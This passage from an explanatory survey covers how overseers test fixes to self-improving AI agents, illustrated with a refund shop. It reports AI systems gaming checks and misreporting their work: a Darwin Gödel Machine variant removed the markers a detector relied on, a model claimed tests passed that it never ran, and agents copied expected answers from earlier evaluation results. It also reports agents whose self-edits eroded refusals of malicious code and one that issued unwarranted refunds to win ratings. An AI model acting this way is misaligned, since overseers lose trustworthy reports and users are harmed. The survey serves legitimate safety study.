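The smallest gain, for GLM-5 on software repair, was one extra success in 66 attempts. GLM-5's largest gain was on AppWorld, where it had added a rule to read every page of results before changing any records, which the refund agent failed to do for the kettle customer. It had also added a rule to give no written answer when a task asks only for an action, so some of the gain may come from learning how the benchmark grades answers.

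These held-back tasks weren't strictly unseen. The models never read the traces, but edits were kept or dropped based on their scores on these tasks, so an edit that did well by luck was more likely to stay. The experiments also started from a deliberately minimal harness, so a team that has already improved its harness may gain less.

Testing is a large part of the cost. Each edit needs two attempts at every task, or 128 runs for the command-line tasks, 200 for software repair and 360 for AppWorld. A shop that tried four edits in each of five rounds, with a test as large as AppWorld's, would need 7,200 runs.

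Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, had a separate model edit the harness of an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash. They held out 40 software-repair tasks until the end of the experiment. They then gave the finished harnesses, unchanged, to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon.

| Method | Tasks solved with Flash, of 40 | Tokens per task with Flash | Tasks solved with Argon, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
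| Original harness | 2 | 114,800 | 4 |
| Original harness, best of three attempts | 2 | 237,600 | Not tested |
| Written rules only | 1 | 60,500 | 6 |
| Rewrite of the whole harness, without checks | 17 | 451,600 | 12 |
| One module at a time, with checks | 16 | 46,700 | 15 |

The written rules told the agent not to finish with an empty or untested change, but with Flash, the share of runs that ended this way on one group of tasks rose from 15% to 30%. Code that blocked such endings eliminated them. This suggests that blocking the refund agent's payment tool until the agent has read every page would be more reliable than telling it to read them.

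Editing one module at a time solved about as many tasks with Flash as the unrestricted rewrite, but used roughly a tenth of the tokens. One accepted edit shortened old tool results, and others made the agent check its work before finishing. The checks rejected an edit that raised the turn limit from 12 to 18, because it lowered the score on the validation tasks and used too many tokens. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that the savings would offset the search's 100 runs in under 100 later tasks. With only 40 test tasks, the gap between 16 and 17 solved means nothing, and the lead of 15 to 12 with Argon isn't convincing either, but the difference in token use is much clearer.

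*ModularRSI* (2026) describes a system in which the agent itself edits five modules separately, then combines them and resolves conflicts. According to Shah and Kathrotia, editing all the modules at once did worse in tests of that system than leaving the harness alone. Their own unrestricted rewrite did far better than the original harness, so a full rewrite doesn't always fail.

*Harness-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write harness repairs. The agent reruns its failed tasks after each repair, and the change in its score is the reward for the model that wrote the repair. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which a later section discusses, also lets an agent change the code that makes the edits.

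### Fixed menus and written remedies

A system can choose a remedy from a fixed list or have a model write one. ResonAct supports both, but Chintada and colleagues don't report separate results for each. None of the other experiments directly compares the two approaches, so the arguments for each are based mostly on how it works.

A menu of remedies, like IBM's symptom database, covers only faults that staff have foreseen, such as an unavailable tool or a repeated call. Staff can test every remedy in advance, but the system can still apply a good remedy to the wrong case. For example, if the shop handles loops by blocking further calls to the orders specialist, a customer asking about four orders may not get all her answers. A retry that usually works can also hide the underlying fault.

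Before the case study began, VIGIL's code included a strategy for waiting for confirmation and using one time format, which were the remedies Robin-A needed. The study therefore partly tests choosing from prepared strategies, and it provides little evidence about faults that nobody has prepared for.

A model can write a remedy for such faults, including the stale line and the unread page, but it can also write one for a fault that doesn't exist. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a single failed run doesn't show whether the agent made a random slip or has a lasting weakness. An overseer that adds a rule after every failure will gradually fill the instructions with unnecessary and contradictory rules. Self-Harness reduces this risk by looking for failures that recur across tasks.

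Written remedies can also interfere with each other. Suppose the overseer blocks refunds until the agent has read every page of orders, and the check gets the page count from the order tool's reply. Later, the overseer shortens tool replies to save tokens and cuts out the page count. Each change works when tested alone, but with both in place, the check can't find the page count and blocks every refund.

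The shop can use both approaches, with a menu to help the current customer and a written remedy to fix the cause. If the order lookup fails, a retry may be enough to finish the conversation. But if the same retry happens 50 times in a week, the overseer has a recurring fault to investigate and enough traces to test a lasting repair.

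## How does it check that a fix worked?

The overseer has written a rule telling the refund agent to read every page of a customer's orders before it pays a refund. The agent may ignore the rule, or the extra reading may spoil conversations that used to go well, so the shop has to test the new version before releasing it to all customers.

### From replay to rollback

A careful shop would work through five steps:

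1. It replays the failed conversations with the new version, in a copy of the shop where no real money moves. If the agent still refunds the wrong kettle, further tests are pointless.
2. It runs similar cases that the overseer didn't see while writing the rule. These held-out cases show whether the rule helps other customers too.
3. It runs cases that the old version handled correctly. A regression gate rejects the new version if more than a set number of them now go wrong.
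4. It gives the new version to a small random share of customers and compares them with everyone else in the same week. Comparing this week with last week would be less reliable, because a sale or a holiday also changes the number of refunds.
5. It keeps the old version and rolls back to it if the results cross a limit that staff set beforehand.

Sometimes a test doesn't show whether a fix worked. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a gate that deploys a version, blocks it, or leaves the decision to a person if the results are inconclusive or the tests cover too little of what the agent does.

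Releasing a fix to only a few customers limits the harm it can do, but also limits how much the shop learns. With 10,000 sessions a week and wrong refunds in 1% of them, a trial on 5% of sessions would include 500 sessions and about five wrong refunds a week. If the new rule doubled the error rate, the trial would cause about five extra wrong refunds in a week, compared with 100 in a full release. But even if the rule changed nothing, the trial would have two or fewer wrong refunds in about 12% of weeks, and staff could easily mistake that for a success. The data leak that happens once in 50,000 sessions would occur in the trial about once in 100 weeks.

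### Pioneer Agent

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this sequence for small language models that each do one job. The shop might use such a model to sort messages into "refund", "missing parcel" and so on. The system, which the company Fastino Labs built around Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a log of the small model's answers. A rule, another model or a person has already marked each answer right or wrong and supplied corrections.

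In the main case study, a small model sorted 2,999 requests into 30 categories and got 453 wrong. Pioneer clustered these failures and labelled each cluster as either fixable by training or external. In one fixable cluster, the model had filed 39 of 40 misclassified flight-status questions under "time", apparently because such questions often begin with "how long". External causes include badly designed prompts, ambiguous requests and wrong labels, such as a weather question that the benchmark had filed under replacement bank cards.

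A cluster can be a coincidence, so Pioneer tests the live model with new inputs that should trigger the same mistake. If it suspects that long messages cause the mistake, it takes messages the model handled correctly and lengthens them until the model fails. It also uses these failures as training material.

Pioneer then builds a training set. Corrected failures make up 40% to 60% of it, and "hard negatives", which look similar but need a different answer, make up another 25% to 35%. If the model has already been trained for the job, 10% to 20% comes from that earlier data, to preserve its earlier abilities. Pioneer always retrains from the original base model, so returning to an earlier training set brings back the earlier behaviour.

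By default, Pioneer accepts the new model only if

a ≥ 0.96 and r ≤ 2

where *a* is its score on the failed cases and *r* the number of regressions in a sample of earlier successes. The model also has to stay within two regressions on the previous round's test set. After any drop in the score, Pioneer goes back to the version before.

In the case study, Pioneer wrote 1,254 training examples. The retrained model got 450 of the 453 failed requests right, but it failed one of the 198 requests that had succeeded before. Pioneer then added 17 examples aimed at the remaining failures, but rolled back the change when the score fell from 99.3% to 98.5%.

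The old model got 84.9% of all 2,999 requests right, and the new model fixed 99.3% of the 453 that the old one got wrong. Atreja and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the two percentages are shares of different sets of requests. Pioneer had also trained the new model on corrected versions of those 453 failures, so replaying them doesn't show how it would do on new requests. The regression test was small, too. One failure in 198 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.4%, or some 60 of the 2,546 requests that the old model got right.

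Pioneer may lower the 0.96 threshold when it decides that training can't fix the remaining failures. The gate then depends on the judgement of the system whose work it is supposed to check. In a second case study, a model had to pick out names of people, places and organisations. Pioneer raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false ones, from 0.345 to 0.810, a large improvement but still well below 0.96.

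### Seven scenarios without a loss

Atreja and colleagues also built a benchmark, AdaptFT-Bench, from synthetic logs for seven tasks. Some inputs contain harmless noise, such as typing errors. Others are "poisonous", meaning they would teach a model something false. For example, one maths problem changes "bought" to "didn't buy", but the official answer still assumes a purchase. The logs arrive in three successive batches, in which 15%, 25% and 40% of the inputs are poisonous. Pioneer tries to filter these out. The comparison method, naive retraining, trains once on each batch, including the wrong corrections, and deploys whatever results.

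| Task and model | Pioneer, clean data only | Pioneer, after three batches | Naive, clean data only | Naive, after three batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.9 | 81.2 | 71.6 | 64.7 |
| School maths, Llama 3.2-3B | 27.8 | 34.8 | 19.8 | 14.5 |
| Science questions, Llama 3.2-3B | 74.2 | 78.4 | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| Trivia, Llama 3.2-3B | 73.5 | 76.1 | 34.0 | 33.1 |
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 90.3 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
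| News summaries, Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 43.1 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| Dialogue summaries, Qwen3-8B | 35.6 | 41.4 | 21.7 | 16.8 |

The summaries have scores for overlap with a reference text, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

The rules of the test guaranteed that Pioneer lost no performance in any of the seven scenarios. It had two attempts at each batch and kept its old model if neither was better. Naive retraining had one attempt and no rollback. If naive retraining had been able to keep its first maths model, Pioneer's final lead with Qwen would have been 9.6 points instead of 16.5.

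The paper's abstract also claims that naive retraining "degrades by up to 43 points", but the table doesn't support this. The 43 points are the final gap between the two methods on trivia, and 39.5 points of that gap existed before any noisy data arrived. From start to finish, naive retraining lost at most 6.9 points, and on science questions it gained 2.9.

A fairer experiment gave every method correct answers to train on and tested each on 572 maths questions. Pioneer, which filters its training data, scored 72.2%. Naive retraining, which uses all the data, scored about 64%, and a model trained only on clean data scored 71.2%. Pioneer clearly beat naive retraining, but its lead over the clean-data model is about six questions, which could be chance.

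Fastino Labs built the agent, the noise and the benchmark, and ran the tests. Even the two case studies, which the paper calls "production-style", used public benchmark data that Fastino had passed through its own platform. The repaired models also answered one request at a time, whereas a refund agent takes many steps and its results vary more.

### What small tests miss

A limit of two regressions sounds strict. Suppose a fix breaks 1% of everything the agent used to do correctly, and the shop tests 300 such cases. On average three will go wrong, but the chance of two or fewer is

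P(X ≤ 2) = 0.99³⁰⁰ + 300 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹⁹ + 44,850 × 0.01² × 0.99²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.42

The gate passes this harmful fix 42% of the time. With 198 cases, as in Pioneer's case study, the gate would pass it 68% of the time. The shop would need about 630 cases to reject such a fix 95% of the time.

The allowance also resets with each fix. A case that broke in one round no longer counts as an earlier success in the next, so damage can build up while every fix passes. Ten fixes that each break 1% of the cases the agent gets right would leave it with about 90% of its original successes. A rule that permits two regressions a round doesn't guarantee that performance never falls, though Atreja and colleagues argue that their gates ensure this.

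The same limit can be too strict for an agent whose behaviour varies. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that a test may pass in one run and fail in the next even when nothing has changed. If the refund agent repeats its earlier successes 98% of the time, 300 cases will produce about six failures even without a fix. A limit of two would reject a harmless fix 94% of the time. A better gate would run the old version on the same cases and count how many more failures the new one has.

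Confirming a modest improvement takes even more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the number of runs each version needs:

n ≈ 16 × s² / g²

where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *g* the difference to detect. It assumes a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of noticing a difference that really exists. To tell 83% success from 80%, s² is about 0.15 and *g* is 0.03, so n is nearly 2,700. A more exact calculation gives about 2,600. With only 300 runs per version, the shop could reliably detect a rise from 80% to 88% but nothing much smaller.

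Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, because cases that are easy or hard for both cancel out. If the fix changes the outcome in only 10% of cases, about 870 cases are enough to detect the same three-point gain.

Developers often use far fewer. Jarmak describes a test of two configurations on five programming tasks. One led by 0.054, mostly because of a single task. After three repeats, the lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task had disappeared. Scores on large benchmarks also vary. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 runs on a software-repair benchmark in which the score from one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36.

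### Testing one fix after another

An overseer that proposes fixes every night will eventually get lucky. If it tests 20 useless fixes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Many systems don't even apply a 5% test and simply keep any change that raises the score. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) tested this rule on small models answering maths problems, with a second model proposing one edit to their instructions per round. The test set had 40 problems, and no real improvement was available. The rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no gain on 120 fresh problems. The smallest model ended up 4.9 points worse.

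Shawn's alternative, PACE, works like a bet. It starts with a stake of 1 and looks only at problems that one version solves and the other doesn't. The stake grows by half when the new version wins and halves when the old one wins. PACE accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins with one loss. A useless edit has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however often the program checks the stake. In the experiment without real improvements, PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. But it can miss small gains. When a modest improvement was available, PACE captured 14 of the 18 points.

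The 5% applies to each edit separately, so 20 useless edits could still produce a false success. Reusing the test set raises the risk, because an overseer can use the scores of its earlier fixes to tailor new ones to those particular cases. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a model that proposed up to eight changes per round to a program for classifying forest land. Each of the 30 runs lasted 200 rounds and reused its own set of 2,000 test cases. Keeping the best-scoring change in each round led to about 390 accepted changes, of which 75 (19%) did not improve the program's performance on 50,000 unseen cases.

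Their method, REUSE, tells the proposing model only which change passed, if any, and withholds the scores. It also demands more evidence as the search goes on. In round *t*, after *p* accepted changes and with *K* candidates per round, each comparison gets an error budget of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where α is the permitted chance of any false acceptance in the whole search and C(t − 1, p) the number of ways to place *p* acceptances in the earlier rounds. With α = 0.05 and four candidates per round, δ is about 0.003 in the first round. A fix would have to repair at least nine cases and break none. By round 10, after two acceptances, δ has shrunk to about 0.000000016, and the fix would have to repair at least 26 cases and break none. A shop with a few hundred test cases may never find a fix that good.

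REUSE accepted no false changes in Sun and colleagues' experiment and improved accuracy by 7.02 points. Keeping the best-scoring change improved it by 7.04 points, so the false changes that method accepted did no lasting harm to accuracy there. A shop has more reason to worry about false changes, because each needless edit to an agent's instructions can change replies that the test doesn't cover. A simpler correction, which divides the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons, also accepted no false changes but gained only 2.35 points. With 10,000 test cases, this correction gained 6.90 points.

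The shop may not need to rule out every false acceptance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) contrasts that goal with controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of acceptances that are false. One useless sentence among 20 good edits may be tolerable in advice about parcels, but it is much harder to accept in the rules for payments.

### Why a fix needs a baseline

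Agents often recover from mistakes without help, so a success after a fix doesn't show that the fix caused it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 in web tasks (32.8%) with no outside help. The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks. An overseer that sent a useless hint after every desktop error would therefore see the agent recover more than half the time.

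The share of errors an agent corrects also depends on its model. In desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%. Both models are old now, so the shop would have to measure its own model's rate. If it changes its model in the same week as its instructions, it can't tell which change helped.

An agent can also correct errors and still fail the task. Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they corrected every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they corrected some, about the same as when they corrected none (20.6%). A fix may therefore increase the number of recoveries without increasing the number of correct refunds.

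Choosing test cases by their past results can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the refund agent has an 80% chance of success on each of 1,000 cases. It will fail about 200 of them. If the shop changes nothing and runs all 1,000 again, about 160 of the 200 failures will now succeed, and about 160 of the 800 successes will now fail. Replaying only the failures would suggest a large improvement, while a regression test on only the successes would suggest serious damage. Running the old version again on the same cases as the new one shows how much of the difference is due to chance. The plain retry in the AgentTether experiment served the same purpose.

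A baseline can also show that an intended fix made things worse. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes a single case from a pilot study, in which a coding agent lacked a testing program. Without a reminder, the agent installed the program. When reminded to reconsider the cause of the error, it first tried writing different code and returned to the installation only after more failures. Without the unaided run for comparison, the reminder would have looked like a success.

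Duan and colleagues suggest that an overseer should wait when an agent is likely to recover. They trained a predictor that caught 59% to 75% of the errors the agents never corrected, depending on the model. They didn't test whether stepping in at those moments would have helped.

### Evidence from live use

*Wink* (2026) reports a live A/B test of a system that watches coding agents and sends them corrections while they work. Compared with sessions that didn't receive corrections, sessions that did had a 4.2% lower share of failed tool calls, used 5.3% fewer tokens, and had 4.2% fewer interventions by engineers. They were also 4.3% shorter, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. These are relative changes, so engineers who used to step in 100 times would now step in about 96 times. The gains are much smaller than those reported on benchmarks. Because the corrections apply only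 to the current session, the trial can't show whether persistent fixes help.

The evidence for persistent fixes is weaker. The tests described so far used benchmarks or synthetic cases, and Dar's examples from production had no comparison group. Atreja and colleagues estimate that repairing the request sorter cost $3.48 and that an engineer at $150 an hour would have cost far more. That is a vendor's estimate, and testing it would require an engineer to do the same repair.

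A busy shop could run its own trial fairly quickly. Showing that a fix cuts wrong refunds from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 sessions with each version. The shop would have those sessions within a week if half its customers got the new version, but it would need more than nine weeks if only 5% did. Because the faster trial exposes ten times the share of customers to a bad fix, the shop would do better to start with 5% and increase the share once the first results rule out serious harm.

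## How can a fix that raises the score do harm?

A fix can pass a replay, a regression gate and a live trial and still leave the shop worse off, because all three tests depend on a score that may measure the wrong thing or miss some of the damage. Repeating a test usually exposes a gain that came from luck, but it doesn't expose a flaw in the score, because the gain reappears every time.

A fix can do harm through reward hacking, in which the score rises but the result it was supposed to measure doesn't improve. Suppose the shop judges its overseer by how many customers reopen their refund tickets. The overseer removes the link for reopening a ticket from the agent's closing email. Reopened tickets fall almost to zero, but the refunds are as wrong as before.

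A score can also measure its target correctly but leave out something that matters. Suppose the shop counts how many customers receive the right amount within five minutes, and the overseer removes the identity check to save time. More customers do get the right amount quickly, but a stranger who has copied an order number from a discarded parcel can now get it too.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, assigns two quantities to each proposed change δ: û(δ), the current evaluator's estimate of its usefulness, and c(δ), the evidence of safety and authorisation needed before the agent adopts it. If u(δ) is the change's real usefulness, deleting the link has û > 0 but u ≤ 0. Deleting the identity check has û > 0 and u > 0, but c is missing. An overseer that accepts every change with û > 0 will accept both. Measuring refunds more accurately would show that deleting the link didn't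 help, but it would only confirm that deleting the identity check saved time. The survey adds that usefulness and safety don't necessarily conflict.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A well-documented case of reward hacking comes from an agent that rewrites its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, named it after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on programming tasks instead. It starts with one agent that can run commands and overwrite files, and repeats five steps:

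1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

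The underlying language model stayed the same throughout. After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. Among other things, the agent had learned to replace exact pieces of text instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and pick the best.

Much of this gain was real. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the original agent. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the developed agent solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0% with the same new model.

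Zhang and colleagues then used the same method to repair a specific fault. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. To detect this, the researchers made the harness insert markers into the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent earned up to one point for avoiding imitations and, if it had none, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over three tasks.

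In 150 rounds, the program found two promising variants. One scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried remedies such as deleting invented tool results from the output. The other reached the maximum of 2.0 after two modifications, but it had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model still invented tool results, but the detector could no longer find them.

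The edit replaced the markers with a structured record of each tool's name, input and result, and a comment described this as a change of format. A reviewer who didn't know that the detector relied on the markers could easily have approved the edit. The variant that disabled the detector also scored higher than the one that had partly fixed the fault.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and this kind of hacking happened more often when they left the code visible. But hiding it wasn't enough, because the agent still controlled the log that the detector read. The refund shop has the same weakness if its overseer can change both the agent and the format of the traces that the overseer's success depends on.

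### Evaluators within the agent's reach

Agents can also find the answers to their tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early runs of a self-improvement loop in which the agents could open files and their workspace still contained the results of earlier evaluations. The agents found the expected answer for the current case in those results and copied it word for word. One test case exposed the cheating because it was accidentally impossible to pass honestly, yet some runs passed it. The shop could plant such a case on purpose, but it would not catch everything. In another incident, an edit with no real content raised the score without breaking any rule.

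*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a soft form of the problem, in which a self-editing harness incorporates details of the tasks it is tested on, and a hard form, in which it edits the files that calculate its score. In one configuration, the model that proposed changes could read the grader's raw error messages, and the system accepted any change that didn't reduce the share of working code. The paper calls the resulting score an artefact. It also disregards its main system's security score of 93.3 on the tasks used in the search and relies on two held-out sets of tasks that the proposing model never saw, where the system scored 86.7 and 66.7. The held-out scores use a different measure from the search score, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the search score is inflated.

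Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, tried to measure how common such edits are. They used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to check the published changes from five systems, round by round, for edits that corrupted how a system ran, scored, selected or recorded its agents, or what it passed on to later rounds. One of their illustrations is a two-line edit, hidden among harmless ones, that sets the recorded accuracy to 100% just before the program saves it.

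| System | Rounds with at least one suspect edit | Suspect edits inherited by the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues count a broken obligation regardless of the model's intent or whether the edit helped its score, so these percentages are not rates of cheating. A log that accidentally loses some results counts the same as a falsified accuracy figure. This may be why the audit flagged most rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine, even though its makers found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents it generated.

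The auditing model also makes mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a round contained ten harmless edits of that kind, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

The real chance is probably lower, because the planted harmless edits closely resembled bad ones and ordinary edits should be easier to recognise. Still, false alarms could make up a sizeable part of the rates in the table.

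In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, suspect edits from the first ten rounds were still present in the best agent after 80 to 100 rounds. An agent that passes its code on to its successors also passes on any fault in its scoring, which makes each successor look better than it is.

Selecting agents by score doesn't always encourage cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested successive versions of a self-rewriting agent on 38 cases of a kind not used in the selection. The original version hacked the reward in 55% of them, a later version in 39% and the latest in 32%. A version designed by people also did so in 39%. The drop from 55% to 32%, equivalent to 21 cases falling to 12, is encouraging but not conclusive, and it isn't known which rewrites caused it.

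### Better at the job, worse at refusing

A fix can also do harm when the agent really does get better at its task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term misevolution for self-modification that leads an agent to unintended or harmful behaviour. They tested how safely agents behaved after changing their memory, workflow, tools or model weights to do ordinary work better.

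**Memory.** A programming agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 software-repair tasks for three rounds and saved the strategies that had helped. Its success rate on a test set of 50 such tasks rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers also tested it on 160 requests for malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the memories to 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The memories were about finishing software tasks, so they included no examples of when to stop. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience without considering whether it applies.

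Memory also caused a form of reward hacking. In one simulation, a customer-service agent handled a customer's requests for 100 rounds. Another model rated each answer, and the agent stored the rating with the action it had taken. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent with ten questions. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. In a related test, a customer asked only "What is your exchange policy?" and the agent issued a refund.

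This was one run with ten test questions at a time, so the exact round means little. But a single memory can affect the next conversation, whereas training usually changes a model gradually. A shop that tests every edit to the instructions but lets the agent write its own memories would not have run a test when the behaviour changed.

The researchers also wrote memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each set contained three successes and three failures that made a bad action look effective. Without the memories, none of the seven models tested behaved unsafely. With them, GPT-5 made unsafe choices in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39, according to the judge in one run. The researchers write in the paper's text that leading models, including GPT-5, made unsafe choices in more than 60% of cases, but their own table shows 35% for GPT-5.

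Safety varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4 was unsafe in all ten customer-service cases but in none of the ten finance cases, one of which involved stealing from a grandmother's retirement account. Shao and colleagues suggest that obvious danger triggers a model's safety training, while a routine refund doesn't. If so, safety training may not prevent the shop's most likely mistakes, which look routine.

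These cases show how easily a biased memory can mislead a model, but not how often deployed agents acquire one. The simulated feedback could be quite artificial. For example, under one of the paper's rating prompts, written for a sales conversation, a representative can get high marks only by lying about a product.

**Workflow.** A program called AFlow used programming tasks to improve the workflow of an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B over 20 rounds. In the original workflow, the model gave one answer. In the improved one, it gave three and chose among them, which raised accuracy from 81.6% to 93.3%. But the new workflow also reduced the refusal rate for malicious code requests from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

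The new workflow contains nothing that looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step tended to prefer detailed answers, including a complete piece of malware over a version that only printed messages. The same preference could explain the lost refusals. If the choosing step takes any answer over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do. If each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of refusing, the chance of three refusals is

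0.363³ ≈ 0.048

This is close to the measured 5.6%. The calculation shows how a sensible way to improve programming answers can almost eliminate refusals, though it isn't proof, because three attempts at the same request are not independent.

Agents based on eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks a compressed archive. The second was similar but contained a risk, such as an archive made to write files outside the intended folder. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. That average includes 34.5% in which the tool itself was vulnerable and 31% in which the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

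One agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. The tool worked, and the agent later used it on medical records. Nobody had checked whether it was suitable for them, and it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

This experiment did not include agents that write a new tool for every task, so it shows that self-made tools are often unsafe, but not that keeping them makes an agent less safe.

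The agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects to create 371 samples, then asked agents to turn each one into a tool. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of the samples.

In Absolute Zero, a model generates programming problems and updates its weights by training on solving them. All the models tested became better at mathematics but less safe, even though the problems and solutions contained nothing harmful. In a run of 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is often shallow and that later training for another purpose can overwrite it. The damage also depended on the training method. A model trained directly on the correct solutions gave safe answers 52.25% of the time, compared with 63.5% for Absolute Zero's usual method.

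SEAgent, a computer-using agent that trains on tasks of increasing difficulty, showed a similar change. Its success rate on tasks in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%, but it began to carry out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing websites.

### What the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of these problems. To counter the effect of memory, they told the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide independently. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the choosing step to avoid harmful answers. They asked agents to assess outside software before turning it into tools, and they briefly trained the self-trained model on 1,000 safety examples.

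| Change | Measure | Before the change | After the change | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Malicious code requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Unsafe choices in the 40 written cases, average of all models | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Malicious code requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Outside tools, Qwen3-235B | Malicious projects refused | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |
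| Model weights, Absolute Zero 7B | Safe answers | Higher than with the remedy | 59.5% | 62.75% |

The programming agent's refusal rate had fallen by 45 percentage points, and the reminder about memory restored 12.5 of them. The instruction to the choosing step restored 7.5 points of a 30.7-point loss, so each fix recovered roughly a quarter of what was lost. The agent's success at repairing software stayed at 60% on the 50 test tasks with the memory reminder, so the shop would have little reason not to use it.

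The warning about outside software had a much larger effect, but the agents still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects. The test included only malicious projects, so it doesn't measure how often a warned agent would reject a good one.

Shao and colleagues recommend a vulnerability scan of each tool an agent writes, and another check by a model whenever an agent uses the tool for a different purpose, but they didn't test this. The later check matters because scanning the medical-records tool when the agent wrote it would probably have found nothing wrong.

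The workflow remedy also has a practical limit, which the paper acknowledges. The researchers knew where to put the warning because they had already studied the new workflow and found the step that caused the harm. Nobody can find that step in a workflow that a program has yet to invent.

### Newer models and longer prompts

The models in the misevolution study are now old. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how memory affects seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The agents collected experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household. The researchers then gave the agents harmful instructions and measured how often they complied.

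| Model and test | Without experience | With experience | With a longer prompt but no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, web | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, household | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, web | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, household | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |

The last column shows a test of whether the memories in the earlier study raised compliance just by lengthening the prompt, since long prompts can distract a model. Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. For these two models, compliance stayed at or close to its original level, or fell below it, so the content of the memories caused the increase.

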